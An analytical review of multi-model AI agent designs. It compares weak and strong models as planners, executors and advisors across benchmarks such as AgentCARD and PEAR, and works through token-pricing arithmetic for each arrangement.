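If the working model always follows the advice, it keeps formal authority, but the advisor has most of the real authority, and the pair behaves like a strong planner with a weak executor. The working model can still choose when to ask, but if the developer fixes those moments too, the arrangement is effectively strong-over-weak. Anthropic's suggested prompt leaves the working model some discretion. The model should give the advice serious weight, but adapt if a step fails or a source contradicts a specific claim. If its own findings conflict with the advice, it should ask the advisor again before switching. Developers could find out how much authority the working model really has by counting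 how often it overrules the advisor.

The same two models can be advisor and working model on one task, and worker and orchestrator on another. If the working model has the advisor solve the whole task and copies out the reply, the strong model is a worker, much as GPT-5 is in ToolOrchestra, and the weak model is an orchestrator that only forwards the request. Anthropic's advisor can't solve a whole task that requires web searches or running code. But it could solve a mathematics problem in its reply, because it can read the problem and needs no tools.

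### Knowing when to ask

A weak model most needs help with the mistakes it doesn't notice, but it has to suspect a mistake before it asks.

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, ran into this problem before Anthropic released its tool. In October 2025, it let its fast, cheap model SWE-1.5 consult Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it called a "smart friend". Yan (2026) reports in *Multi-Agents* that this saved time and money, but that SWE-1.5 was too weak for the arrangement to work well, and was especially bad at choosing when to consult Sonnet and which questions to send. Its successor, SWE-1.6, scored about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on a software-engineering benchmark and did better in this role, but still not well enough for Cognition.

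Yan suggests making the weak model ask for advice at least once on every task, or always in certain situations, such as when two sets of code changes conflict. He also found that broad questions like "what should I do?" worked better than narrow ones, because they let the stronger model decide what mattered. The stronger model needs some guidance too, because when the weak model hasn't read an important file, the stronger one tends to make up theories about the file instead of telling the weak model to read it and ask again.

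Cognition had more success when both models were strong. It ran Claude and GPT models together in its product, and Yan reports gains on the trickiest problems. The working model then had to decide which model was better at a task such as debugging or writing tests, rather than whether a problem was too hard for it. This is closer to routing between models of similar strength than to a weak model directing a strong one.

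Anthropic's tests also show that models often misjudge when to consult the advisor. The company tried reminding models that hadn't consulted it by their second turn, and also tried a strict rule that models must consult it before changing anything.

| Working model | Change | Effect on success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | Reminder | Up about 7 points |
| Sonnet | Reminder | No measurable effect |
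| Opus | Reminder | Slightly down |
| Haiku 4.5, programming | Strict rule | Up about 7.5 points |
| Haiku 4.5, web research | Strict rule | Down about 4 points |
| Opus, on tasks where it asked too rarely | Strict rule | Up about 7 to 10 points |
| Opus, on a mixture of tasks | Strict rule | Roughly no change |

On programming tasks, a crude rule for when to ask for advice did better than Haiku's own judgement, so Haiku must have missed moments when advice would have helped. But the same rule made Haiku worse at web research, so developers can't fix this just by making the model ask every time. The results for Opus suggest that stronger models also misjudge when to ask.

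Asking too early can also waste the consultation. On tasks where the working model would normally first ask on turn seven or later, scores dropped by 3 to 4 points when it was reminded to ask on turn two. Anthropic suggests that the advisor has little information that early, and that the early consultation can replace a better-timed one.

Amp, another coding agent, has relied on its users to decide when to consult the stronger model. In Amp's *Oracle*, from July 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 writes the code and can consult OpenAI's o3, which can read the project's files but not change them. Amp didn't push Sonnet to consult o3 because that would add cost and delay. Users could request a consultation in their prompts, for example by telling Sonnet to have the oracle (o3) review the latest changes. This works only when a person is watching the agent and can tell that it is struggling.

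Amp's choice of models also shows that the better advisor isn't always the better worker. When GPT-5 replaced o3 that October, Amp's *GPT-5 Oracle* praised the new model's planning and debugging but found it less likely than Sonnet to carry a task through to the end, so Sonnet stayed in charge. Amp's *GPT-5.4, The New Oracle*, from March 2026, reports an average response time of 4.9 minutes, down from 6.7 with the previous model. At that speed, an unnecessary consultation wastes several minutes as well as money.

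### Training and redesign

Yan expects training to teach weak models when to ask for help. ToolOrchestra gives some support for this, since its small model learned to call GPT-5 less often while scoring higher. *The Protege Pattern* describes SWE-Protégé, in which a small model does routine programming and consults a frontier model on harder decisions. SWE-Protégé beat the previous best small model by 25.4 points and cost 13 to 15 cents per task, compared with 54 cents to $1.24 for the frontier model alone. Its lead over another small model doesn't show that it matched the frontier model's accuracy.

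Daily Dose of Data Science describes an experiment that reversed Anthropic's arrangement, with a small model advising stronger ones that did the work. Researchers trained only the advisor. With its advice, GPT-5's score on a tax-filing test rose from 31.2% to 53.6%. Gemini 3 Pro solved software tasks at the same rate, but in an average of 26.3 steps instead of 31.7. The results suggest that a small model can learn things about a task that help a stronger one, but the experiment didn't test whether a weak model can recognise its own limits.

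Cognition has since changed its design, partly because switching between models in the "smart friend" design caused expensive cache misses, according to ZenML's *Multi-Model Routing for Cost-Efficient AI Code Generation*. In its newer system, Devin Fusion, frontier models plan and review the work and cheaper models carry it out, so the system depends less on a cheap model recognising when a task is too hard for it. Cognition reports that Devin Fusion scored 63.2 on the programming benchmark FrontierCode at $1.43 per task, while Claude Fable 5.1 on medium effort scored 63.6 at $2.68.

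## Experiments that swap models between the planning and executing roles

Devin Fusion gives the planning to strong models and most of the other work to cheaper ones. Researchers can test whether this works better than the reverse by swapping the models between roles while keeping the team's design fixed. In some experiments, a strong executor does almost as well under a weak planner as under a strong one, but in others, the weak planner lowers the team's performance to the weak model's own level or below.

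### How AgentCARD pairs its models

Jiang and colleagues, who scored MiniMax-M2.7 above Claude Opus 4.6 at using tools, built a test suite called AgentCARD to compare pairings of planner and executor models. They ran all 16 combinations of four commercial models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, MiniMax-M2.7 and GLM-5.1) in the two roles. They also paired smaller and larger versions of two open model families, Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS.

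The tasks come from five benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests tool use, FinanceBench contains questions about company reports, and SWE-bench Lite contains bugs to fix. In MedAgentBench, the agent works with a simulated patient record system, and in IMO-AnswerBench, it solves olympiad mathematics problems using Python.

The planner sees the task and the tool list, and writes one numbered plan. Each step must name the exact tool, its inputs and what to do with the result, so that the executor needs "ZERO judgment calls". The executor then carries out the plan over many turns, and the planner doesn't see the results. The executor's instructions are to follow the steps, but also to try another tool or input when a call fails and to work out any value the plan leaves out.

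### Weak commercial planners usually did little harm

Every model in AgentCARD works from a plan, so the closest measure of a model's strength is its score when it both plans and executes. For each benchmark, the table below takes the commercial model with the lowest such score and shows how the other three scored when they executed its plans. The figure in brackets is the executor's score when it planned for itself.

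| Benchmark | Weakest model (score in both roles) | GPT-5.4 executes | Opus 4.6 executes | MiniMax-M2.7 executes | GLM-5.1 executes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | Opus 4.6 (51.3%) | 68.8% (70.7%) | – | 66.1% (68.5%) | 69.1% (72.4%) |
| MedAgentBench | GPT-5.4 (71.7%) | – | 88.3% (93.3%) | 76.7% (73.3%) | 93.3% (90.0%) |
| IMO-AnswerBench | GPT-5.4 (54.0%) | – | 76.0% (80.2%) | 56.2% (59.4%) | 68.8% (62.5%) |
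| FinanceBench | GPT-5.4 (44.7%) | – | 47.3% (45.3%) | 47.3% (48.7%) | 43.3% (54.7%) |
| SWE-bench Lite | MiniMax-M2.7 (20.2%) | 48.1% (68.2%) | 49.1% (66.4%) | – | 52.0% (68.0%) |

In 11 of the 12 pairings outside programming, the executor scored no more than five points lower with the weak planner's plan than with its own, and in four of those 11 it scored higher. These gains are too small to mean much. Jiang and colleagues don't say how many tasks they used, but the MedAgentBench scores for these models are all consistent with a set of 60, in which case GLM-5.1's gain of 3.3 points there would be two tasks.

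On the programming benchmark, by contrast, MiniMax-M2.7's plans lowered the other models' scores by 16 to 20 points. Yet when GPT-5.4 planned and MiniMax executed, the team solved 76.2% of the tasks, more than any other team on that benchmark. MiniMax solved only 20.2% when it filled both roles, so it seems to plan software fixes poorly but execute them well. A model can therefore be weak overall and still be the right choice for one of the roles.

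Jiang and colleagues report a 44-point gain for the GPT-5.4 and MiniMax team, but they use a lenient baseline, a mixture of the two single-model teams with the same average cost. The published scores imply a mixture that sends a quarter of the tasks to an all-GPT-5.4 team and the rest to an all-MiniMax team, which would solve 0.25 × 68.2 + 0.75 × 20.2 = 32.2%. The gain over the all-GPT-5.4 team is eight points. Picking the luckiest of many teams is unlikely to explain all of that gain, because Jiang and colleagues also chose the best team on a random half of the tasks and tested it on the other half. Over five such splits, they chose the GPT-5.4 and MiniMax team most often, and it solved 75.6% of the held-out tasks.

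### Measuring which role matters more

The benefit of a better executor may depend on which model is planning, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't measure how much each role contributes. Jiang and colleagues therefore use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it.

They take a weaker model $W$ and a stronger one $S$, and test all four teams. If $a_{SW}$ is the accuracy with the strong model planning and the weak one executing, and so on for the other teams, the values of upgrading the planner and the executor are

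$$\phi_P = \tfrac{1}{2}(a_{SW} - a_{WW}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(a_{SS} - a_{WS}),$$

$$\phi_E = \tfrac{1}{2}(a_{WS} - a_{WW}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(a_{SS} - a_{SW}).$$

Each formula averages two gains from upgrading the same role, one measured with the weak model in the other role and one with the strong model there. The results of the two formulas always add up to the total gain, $a_{SS} - a_{WW}$.

On FinanceBench, with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 as the weak model and the 27-billion-parameter version as the strong one, the small model scored 28.7% in both roles. With the large model planning and the small one executing, the score fell to 20.0%. With the small model planning and the large one executing, it rose to 60.0%. The large model in both roles scored 57.3%. So

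$$\phi_P = \tfrac{1}{2}(20.0 - 28.7) + \tfrac{1}{2}(57.3 - 60.0) = -5.7,$$

$$\phi_E = \tfrac{1}{2}(60.0 - 28.7) + \tfrac{1}{2}(57.3 - 20.0) = +34.3.$$

The whole improvement came from the executor, and a better planner slightly lowered the score. The 60.0% is also higher than the score of any all-commercial team on FinanceBench. However, its lead over the large Qwen model in both roles is only four questions if the test used all 150 FinanceBench questions, which is consistent with the scores.

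The same two models gave the opposite result on MedAgentBench. The small model scored 60% in both roles. Using the large model only as executor raised the score to 62%, while using it only as planner raised it to 88%. The large model scored 92% in both roles.

| Benchmark | Weak and strong model | Weak in both roles | Strong plans, weak executes | Weak plans, strong executes | Strong in both roles | Value of better planner | Value of better executor |
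|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinanceBench | Qwen3.5, 4B and 27B | 28.7% | 20.0% | 60.0% | 57.3% | −5.7 | +34.3 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | GPT-OSS, 20B and 120B | 50.0% | 43.8% | 75.0% | 75.0% | −3.1 | +28.1 |
| MCP-Atlas | GPT-OSS, 20B and 120B | 18.7% | 24.6% | 38.8% | 29.8% | −1.5 | +12.6 |
| SWE-bench Lite | GPT-OSS, 20B and 120B | 8.1% | 14.6% | 6.8% | 25.8% | +12.8 | +5.0 |
| SWE-bench Lite | Qwen3.5, 4B and 27B | 28.2% | 40.3% | 19.8% | 47.6% | +20.0 | −0.5 |
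| MedAgentBench | Qwen3.5, 4B and 27B | 60.0% | 88.0% | 62.0% | 92.0% | +29.0 | +3.0 |

In half of these rows, pairing the weak planner with the strong executor did at least as well as using the strong model in both roles. In the two SWE-bench rows, that pairing did worse than using the weak model in both roles.

The Shapley value is an average, so it can hide how a stronger executor affects a team with a weak planner. With the Qwen models on SWE-bench, upgrading the executor lowered the score by 8.4 points under the small planner and raised it by 7.3 under the large one. The average is about −0.5, which makes the executor look irrelevant, even though the better executor helped when it had a good plan and did harm when it had a bad one. For anyone considering a weak planner, the score of that specific team is more informative than the average.

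Jiang and colleagues conclude that each benchmark has a bottleneck role, which stays the same whichever models are used. Their evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. When they used MiniMax-M2.7 as the weak model and GLM-5.1 as the strong one, the planner was still worth more than the executor on MedAgentBench, at 11.7 points to 5.0, but the two roles were nearly equal on SWE-bench, at 25.3 and 22.6.

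One of the calculations also seems to contain an error. On MCP-Atlas, the published score is 28.4% when GLM-5.1 plans for the larger Qwen model, but the Shapley calculation uses 67.0% for the same pair. With 67.0%, a better planner adds 2.0 points and a better executor adds 5.9. Using the published score would change these values to about −17 and −13, so improving either role would appear to lower performance substantially.

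### A small planner on SWE-bench

AgentCARD's most striking result in favor of having a weak model plan for a stronger one comes from GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model. It solved only 8.1% of the SWE-bench tasks when it filled both roles. When it planned for GLM-5.1, the pair solved 72%, compared with 68% for GLM-5.1 in both roles. When it planned for Opus 4.6, the pair solved 67.8%, compared with 66.4% for Opus in both roles.

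The four-point lead over GLM-5.1 may amount to a single task. Jiang and colleagues report margins of ±2.0 and ±2.3 points on the two scores, describing them as standard deviations in one place and as 95% confidence intervals in another. The margins are too narrow to be 95% intervals that allow for the choice of tasks, since even with all 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, the interval around 72% would be about ±5 points. The experiment probably used far fewer tasks, because every SWE-bench score with GLM-5.1 executing is a multiple of 4%, as it would be with 25 tasks. In that case, the two model teams would have solved 18 and 17 tasks, and the interval would be about ±18 points.

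The scores of other planners with the same executor are erratic:

| Planner for GLM-5.1 on SWE-bench Lite | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 72% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 72% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 72% |
| GLM-5.1 | 68% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 52% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44% |
| Opus 4.6 | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 28%, or 72% according to the accompanying text |

Chance is unlikely to explain all of this, since even with only 25 tasks, the gap between GPT-OSS-20B and Opus 4.6 would be ten tasks. Planning ability doesn't explain it either. Opus planned well for MiniMax, raising its score from 20.2% to 60.1%. GPT-OSS-20B was a much better planner for Opus than the larger GPT-OSS-120B (67.8% against 44.3%), but a worse one for GPT-5.4 (51.7% against 64.2%).

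GLM-5.1 might have ignored GPT-OSS-20B's plans. A vague plan leaves a strong executor free to investigate and fix the bug its own way, while a detailed plan with one wrong file name could mislead it. That would explain why a planner that can hardly fix anything got better results than two of the strongest models available, but it would also mean that GPT-OSS-20B contributed nothing. Running GLM-5.1 on the same tasks without a plan would test this, but Jiang and colleagues didn't do that.

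### Planners that strong executors couldn't rescue

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PEAR*, found much clearer harm from weak planners. Their benchmark is mainly for studying attacks on teams of agents, but they also used it to measure how well different pairings of planner and executor did ordinary work. The 84 tasks cover banking, Slack messages, travel bookings and office administration. In one, the agent must book a hotel room only if the hotel's rating is above 4.

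The planner can look at the state of the environment, such as the user's bank account, but can't change anything. It writes a plan and hands it to the executor, which returns its results. The planner can then look again and write a new plan. This makes it more like a full orchestrator than AgentCARD's planner is, since that planner writes only one plan.

Dong and colleagues ran each pairing five times. For three of the model families, they tested all four combinations of a weaker and a stronger model, so the Shapley formula also works on those scores. The last two columns of the table show the results.

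| Weak and strong model | Weak in both roles | Strong plans, weak executes | Weak plans, strong executes | Strong in both roles | Value of better planner | Value of better executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini | 57.7% | 71.8% | 48.7% | 70.2% | +17.8 | −5.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash | 29.6% | 40.8% | 33.8% | 64.4% | +20.9 | +13.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 76.2% | 75.0% | 78.1% | 79.0% | −0.2 | +3.0 |

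With GPT-5-nano planning, the score was nine points lower when the stronger GPT-5-mini executed the plans than when GPT-5-nano executed them itself. Each score has a margin of error of about three points, so the gap may be partly chance. But there is no sign that the stronger executor made up for the weak plans, since the pair scored more than 20 points below GPT-5-mini doing both jobs. When GPT-5-mini planned and GPT-5-nano executed, the pair did as well as GPT-5-mini doing both.

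In the Gemini results, the executor mattered as well as the planner. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 64.4% when it filled both roles, but only 40.8% when it planned for the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash. Replacing the planner instead also lowered the score by more than 20 points.

It hardly mattered which of the DeepSeek models planned. They scored within three points of each other in both roles, so although having V3 plan for R1 technically puts a weaker model over a stronger one, the difference in ability was too small for a swap to reveal much.

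A separate experiment shows how much the planner in this system depends on remembering earlier steps. Dong and colleagues removed both agents' memory of previous steps in the same task, then restored it either to the planner alone or to both agents. With GPT-5-mini planning for GPT-5-nano, the team scored 65.6% without memory, 81.0% when only the planner had it, and 81.6% when both did. Giving the executor memory as well added almost nothing, because the planner could tell it what to do next. The planner's judgement and mistakes therefore affect the task in every round.

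### When the size of the workers hardly mattered

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* varies the size of both the orchestrator and its workers. The orchestrator, based on Qwen3, has 8 or 32 billion parameters. It sends small jobs to three workers, which search the web, write code and read files. The workers have 1.7, 8 or 32 billion parameters. The paper also tests each model with and without step-by-step reasoning before it acts.

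Reasoning by the orchestrator made by far the largest difference on GAIA's 165 questions. With 8-billion-parameter models in every role, the system scored 12.7% without reasoning, 15.8% when only the workers reasoned, and 23.0% when only the orchestrator did. Changing the workers' size had a visible effect only when neither the orchestrator nor the workers reasoned.

| 8-billion-parameter orchestrator | 1.7B workers | 8B workers | 32B workers |
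|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 7.9% | 12.7% | 13.3% |
| With reasoning | 23.0% | 23.0% | 23.6% |

The paper concludes that the planner, not the executor, limits such systems. The design of the workers may explain much of this. Each worker gets a short description of its job and answers once, with no chance to look at a result and try again, so a large model can't show much of its ability. When the orchestrator reasons, it also calls its workers only 1.1 times per question on average across the paper's benchmarks, compared with 2.7 times when it doesn't.

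On the AIME mathematics problems, the orchestrator that reasoned didn't call its workers, but the system still scored 55.0%, ten points more than the 32-billion-parameter model with the same tools and no workers. That lead likely came from the progress summaries the system gives the orchestrator at each step, because the score fell to 36.7% when the researchers removed them.

GAIA was also very hard for all these models. A score of 23% on 165 questions has a 95% interval of about ±6 points, so the test could easily miss a moderate benefit from better workers. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 23.0% when it worked alone with tools and reasoning, and the 8-billion-parameter orchestrator directing workers of that size got one more question right.

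### Why the results differ

How much a stronger planner helps depends largely on how much of the task a plan can settle in advance. Jiang and colleagues point out that a MedAgentBench question depends on choosing the one correct request to the records system. If the planner chooses the wrong one, the task fails even if the executor carries out the request perfectly. On FinanceBench, the planner can say little more than "find the depreciation figure", which a small model can write about as well as a large one, and the executor has to locate the figure in the report.

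Some tasks barely need a plan. Kim and colleagues examined agents' work in PlanCraft, the planning game on which every kind of team did worse than a single agent. To build a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite into place and crafted the wall. A team with an orchestrator assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall, although looking up the recipe took one step and every agent could already see the inventory. Kim and colleagues' financial tasks, by contrast, divide naturally by topic, and a weaker model may be able to find such an obvious split.

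The size of the gap between the models matters too. On MedAgentBench, a 27-billion-parameter executor scored only 62% with a 4-billion-parameter planner. Opus 4.6, however, scored between 86.7% and 93.3% as executor whichever commercial model planned for it. The commercial models may all plan well enough for this benchmark that a stronger planner adds little. GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash apparently did not plan well enough for Dong and colleagues' tasks. If there is such a threshold, calling a planner "weak" is misleading without some idea of what the task demands.

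The executor's instructions may explain more of the disagreement than either of these. AgentCARD's executor is allowed to try a different tool when a step fails, and it must continue until it reaches an answer. Dong and colleagues tell their executor to follow the steps "exactly in the given order", to skip nothing, and to mark a failed step as pending and move on. A strong model working under those rules has almost no way to repair a bad plan. In Liu's coding team, the worker followed GPT-5-mini's bad plans in much the same way.

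This explanation fits AgentCARD's mild results outside programming, but it doesn't explain why MiniMax's plans hurt performance so much on SWE-bench, where the executors were free to depart from them. Neither team has tested the effect of the instructions directly, which they could do by running the same pairs of models once with a strict executor and once with a flexible one.

A team's tools can limit it more than its models do. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) tested single agents on 330 tasks in ServiceNow, a platform for managing office IT. With a catalogue of 83 ready-made tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 11.5% of the tasks and the stronger Opus 4.6 completed 16.1%. With a command line, which let them write their own requests to the platform, Sonnet completed 73.6% and Opus 79.1%. Upgrading the model added about five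 percentage points, while changing the tools added more than 60. An experiment that swapped executors limited to the catalogue would have found that the executor's ability hardly mattered, because the catalogue lacked tools that many of the tasks required.

Results from one family of models may not hold for another. When Kim and colleagues added an orchestrator and workers on the financial benchmark, the average score of Google's models rose from 28% to 74%, while that of OpenAI's rose from 46.5% to 79%. The experiments with small agents used only Qwen3, and Dong and colleagues always paired models from the same company. AgentCARD pairs models from different companies, which is more realistic, but a pair's bad score may reflect a mismatch between how one model writes plans and how the other reads them.

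### What a swap can't measure

AgentCARD tests only part of an orchestrator's work, because its planner never judges or combines results. A weak model may write an adequate plan yet be unable to tell whether a strong worker has carried it out correctly. AgentCARD's pilot with an added verifier doesn't test this either, because the verifier checks the plan before the work begins. Dong and colleagues' planner does see the executor's results, and their experiments show some of the worst damage from weak planners. This hints that weak models find judging harder than planning, but only weakly, because the two systems differ in many other ways.

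A strong model's score when it fills both roles is a poor guide to how well it works alone, because writing a complete plan before seeing any results can help or hinder it. Jiang and colleagues cite a public leaderboard on which GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 each complete about 50% of MCP-Atlas tasks as single agents. When one model filled both roles in an AgentCARD team, GPT-5.4 scored 70.7% and Opus 4.6 scored 51.3%. The leaderboard uses different software, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the two-role design helped GPT-5.4 a great deal and Opus hardly at all.

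If the design can raise one model's score by that much, it can presumably lower another's. GLM-5.1 solved 68% of the SWE-bench tasks when it had to write a full plan and then follow it, and 72% when it followed GPT-OSS-20B's plans. Without the requirement to write and follow a full plan, it might have solved more than 72% or fewer. Until someone runs that comparison, the result shows that GLM-5.1 can succeed with a weak planner, but not that the weak planner's plans helped.

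## Where the money goes in each arrangement

Even when a weak planner does no harm, there is little reason to use one unless it saves money. In a planner–executor team it saves very little, because the executor accounts for most of the cost. A weak orchestrator cuts costs substantially only when it gives the strong model a small part of the work.

### Adding up the bill

AI companies charge by the token, at different prices for reading and writing. If $i$ stands for a role in the team, such as planner or executor, a task costs

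$$C = \sum_i \left( p_i^{\text{in}} N_i^{\text{in}} + p_i^{\text{store}} N_i^{\text{store}} + p_i^{\text{cache}} N_i^{\text{cache}} + p_i^{\text{out}} N_i^{\text{out}} \right).$$

Each $N$ is a number of tokens and each $p$ is the price of one token. The four terms cover text the model reads at the ordinary price, text it reads and stores in a cache, text it rereads from the cache, and text it writes. Jiang and colleagues use this formula in AgentCARD without the storage term, so their cost figures leave out the surcharge that some companies add for storing text.

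They estimate that an executor reads about 200 times as many tokens as the planner writes. In a FinanceBench run with MiniMax-M2.7 as planner and GLM-5.1 as executor, the planner wrote an average of 634 tokens per task and the executor read 239,071, or 377 times as many.

The executor reads so much because, like any agent, it rereads its transcript at every step. Suppose it starts with 2,500 tokens of instructions, including the plan, and each step adds 1,000 tokens of tool calls and results. Over $n$ steps it reads

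$$2{,}500\,n + 1{,}000 \times \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

tokens. For 20 steps that comes to 240,000, although the transcript is only 21,500 tokens long when the executor reads it for the last time. For 40 steps it comes to 880,000, so doubling the length of the job multiplies the reading by 3.7.

### The most a cheaper planner can save

The gap in cost between the executor and the planner is much smaller than the gap in tokens, because input tokens are cheaper than output tokens and cached input tokens are cheaper still. Across AgentCARD's two-model teams, the executor cost a median of 6.3 times as much as the planner.

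If the planner costs $P$ and the executor costs $rP$, the team costs $(1+r)P$. A free planner would save $1/(1+r)$ of the bill. At $r = 6.3$, that is 14%, and a free executor would save the other 86%.

| Benchmark | Executor's cost as a multiple of the planner's (median) | Most a free planner could save | Most a free executor could save |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench | 2.1 | 32% | 68% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 4.3 | 19% | 81% |
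| FinanceBench | 6.2 | 14% | 86% |
| MCP-Atlas | 10.2 | 9% | 91% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 13.8 | 7% | 93% |

The multiple tends to be higher on benchmarks that require more tool calls. These medians include teams that pair an expensive planner with a cheap executor and teams that do the reverse, so they reflect the models' prices as well as their workloads. To estimate what a cheaper planner would save, a developer should use the value of $r$ for their current team.

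AgentCARD's measured costs fit this pattern. On IMO-AnswerBench, keeping Claude Opus 4.6 as planner but replacing it as executor with the open model Qwen3.5-27B cut the cost per task from $1.283 to $0.108 with no loss of accuracy. On MedAgentBench, where planning is a larger share of the cost, the same change only halved the total.

Jiang and colleagues say that the SWE-bench teams in which small open models plan for GLM-5.1 are 5 to 10 times cheaper than the best team, which cost 2.1 cents per task. That claim is hard to reconcile with the bound. Those teams would have to cost less than half a cent per task, even though GLM-5.1 appears to be a more expensive executor than MiniMax, which the best team used. The claim probably refers only to the planner's cost.

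### One task, four teams

Suppose the planner reads 5,000 tokens and writes 1,000. The executor takes the 20 steps described above, reading 240,000 tokens and writing 5,000. The strong model costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, as Opus 4.6 does, and the weak one costs $0.40 and $1.60, as MiniMax-M2.7 did in April 2026. Without caching, the four possible teams cost:

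| Team | Planner | Executor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong in both roles | $0.050 | $1.325 | $1.375 |
| Strong-over-weak | $0.050 | $0.104 | $0.154 |
| Weak-over-strong | $0.004 | $1.325 | $1.329 |
| Weak in both roles | $0.004 | $0.104 | $0.108 |

A strong orchestrator with a weak worker costs 89% less than using the strong model in both roles, and a weak orchestrator with a strong worker costs 3% less. If the strong model could do the job in the same 20 steps without a plan, it would cost about $1.325, slightly less than pairing it with a weak orchestrator.

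The calculation also assumes that the executor does the same amount of work whichever model plans. If a mistake in the weak planner's plan adds one step at the end of the strong executor's run, that step costs about 12 cents, while using the weak planner saved less than 5 cents.

### Calling the strong model less often

A weak orchestrator does save money if it gives most of the work to a weak worker and calls the strong one only for the hard parts. If a fraction $f$ of the execution goes to the strong worker, the example costs

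$$C(f) = 0.0036 + 1.325 f + 0.104\,(1-f)$$

dollars. At one-tenth, that is about $0.23, or 83% less than using the strong model throughout. At one-half, it is $0.72. Orchestrator-8B and Anthropic's advisor tool save money in much this way.

The amount the strong worker has to read affects the cost as much as how often the orchestrator calls it. Giving it two of the 20 steps costs about 4 cents if it starts afresh from a short brief, but 22 cents if the steps come at the end and it has to read the full transcript at each one. A good brief can save a lot of money, but a weak orchestrator may leave out something the worker needs.

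At these prices, strong-over-weak costs 15 cents, which is still cheaper than the weak orchestrator's team unless that team's strong worker does under 4% of the execution.

### What caching changes

Caching reduces the executor's bill much more than the planner's, because the executor keeps rereading the same text and the planner reads its instructions only once. In the example, the executor stores 21,500 tokens in the cache and rereads 218,500 from it. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Opus 4.6 at $6.25 per million tokens to store text for five minutes and $0.50 to reread it, so the strong executor's cost falls from $1.325 to $0.369.

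The executor then costs 7.4 times as much as the planner, close to AgentCARD's median, instead of 26.5 times. A free planner could now save 12% of the all-strong bill instead of 4%, but the bill is much smaller, so the saving is still 5 cents.

Orchestrators that wait for workers may benefit less from caching. If a worker takes ten minutes, the orchestrator's five-minute cache will have expired, and the developer pays again to process the conversation. Anthropic can store the text for an hour at twice the ordinary input price.

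### Prices in late 2026

The price gap between expensive and cheap models has widened since AgentCARD's tests. In April, Opus 4.6 cost 12 to 16 times as much as MiniMax. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic cut the price of its top models by 20% on 9 November. Even after that cut, Anthropic's current *Pricing* lists Fable 5.2 at $8 for input and $40 for output, 80 times the price of Haiku 5.5 ($0.10 and $0.50). OpenAI charges 100 times as much for GPT-6 Astra ($10 and $50) as for GPT-6 Luna ($0.10 and $0.50).

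With caching for the executor, the same example costs:

| Strong and weak model | Strong in both roles | Strong-over-weak | Weak-over-strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5 | 53.9¢ | 8.7¢ | 46.0¢ |
| Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | 29.1¢ | 4.7¢ | 25.2¢ |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna | 83.7¢ | 10.7¢ | 73.8¢ |

Weak-over-strong now saves 12% to 15%, and strong-over-weak saves 84% to 87%. Cheaper weak models can't cut the cost of weak-over-strong much further, because its planner already costs only a tenth of a cent.

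The weak orchestrator that calls a strong worker sparingly gains more from these changes. The task costs about 5.4 cents when Haiku directs the work and does all but a tenth of the execution, which it leaves to Fable, compared with 8.7 cents when Fable plans and Haiku executes. The first arrangement stays cheaper until Fable does about 17% of the execution. Most of this change comes from caching, which lowers the cost of using Fable as an executor but not as a planner. The estimate is somewhat generous, because Fable can't use Haiku's cache.

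List prices can also mislead when they come from different generations of models. Opus 5.5 costs 20% less per token than Opus 4.6, but Anthropic says its newer models split the same text into about 30% more tokens. A million-token document that cost $5 to read with Opus 4.6 would therefore cost about $5.20 with Opus 5.5.

Long transcripts can also cost more per token. Haiku 5.5's prices, including the price of rereading cached tokens, rise fivefold for any request over 100,000 tokens. Without caching, a 100,000-token request costs 1 cent to read and a 110,000-token request costs 5.5 cents. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, input and cache prices double above 272,000 tokens. An orchestrator can avoid these surcharges by splitting a long job among several workers with shorter transcripts.

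### Failed attempts and extra rounds

AgentCARD reports the cost per attempted task, whether or not the team solves it. Dividing by the success rate gives the cost per solved task. The table below does this for the uncached example, using AgentCARD's SWE-bench scores for the same two models. The token counts are still invented, so only the comparison between teams is informative.

| Team | Cost per attempt | Solved | Cost per solved task |
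|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 in both roles | $1.375 | 66.4% | $2.07 |
| Opus 4.6 plans, MiniMax-M2.7 executes | $0.154 | 60.1% | $0.26 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 plans, Opus 4.6 executes | $1.329 | 49.1% | $2.71 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 in both roles | $0.108 | 20.2% | $0.53 |

The weak planner saves 5 cents per attempt but adds 64 cents to the cost of each solved task. The all-weak team costs the least per attempt but twice as much per solved task as the strong-over-weak team.

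A full orchestrator also costs more than a planner that writes one plan, because it rereads the workers' reports on every later call. Suppose an orchestrator starts with 5,000 tokens, receives eight reports of 2,000 tokens one after another, and writes 3,000 tokens in total. It reads 117,000 tokens over nine calls, which costs 66 cents with the strong model and 5 cents with the weak one, without caching. If the workers still cost $1.325, the strong orchestrator accounts for about a third of the total, which is the most that a cheaper orchestrator could save. A cheap orchestrator therefore makes more sense in systems with many rounds of delegation.

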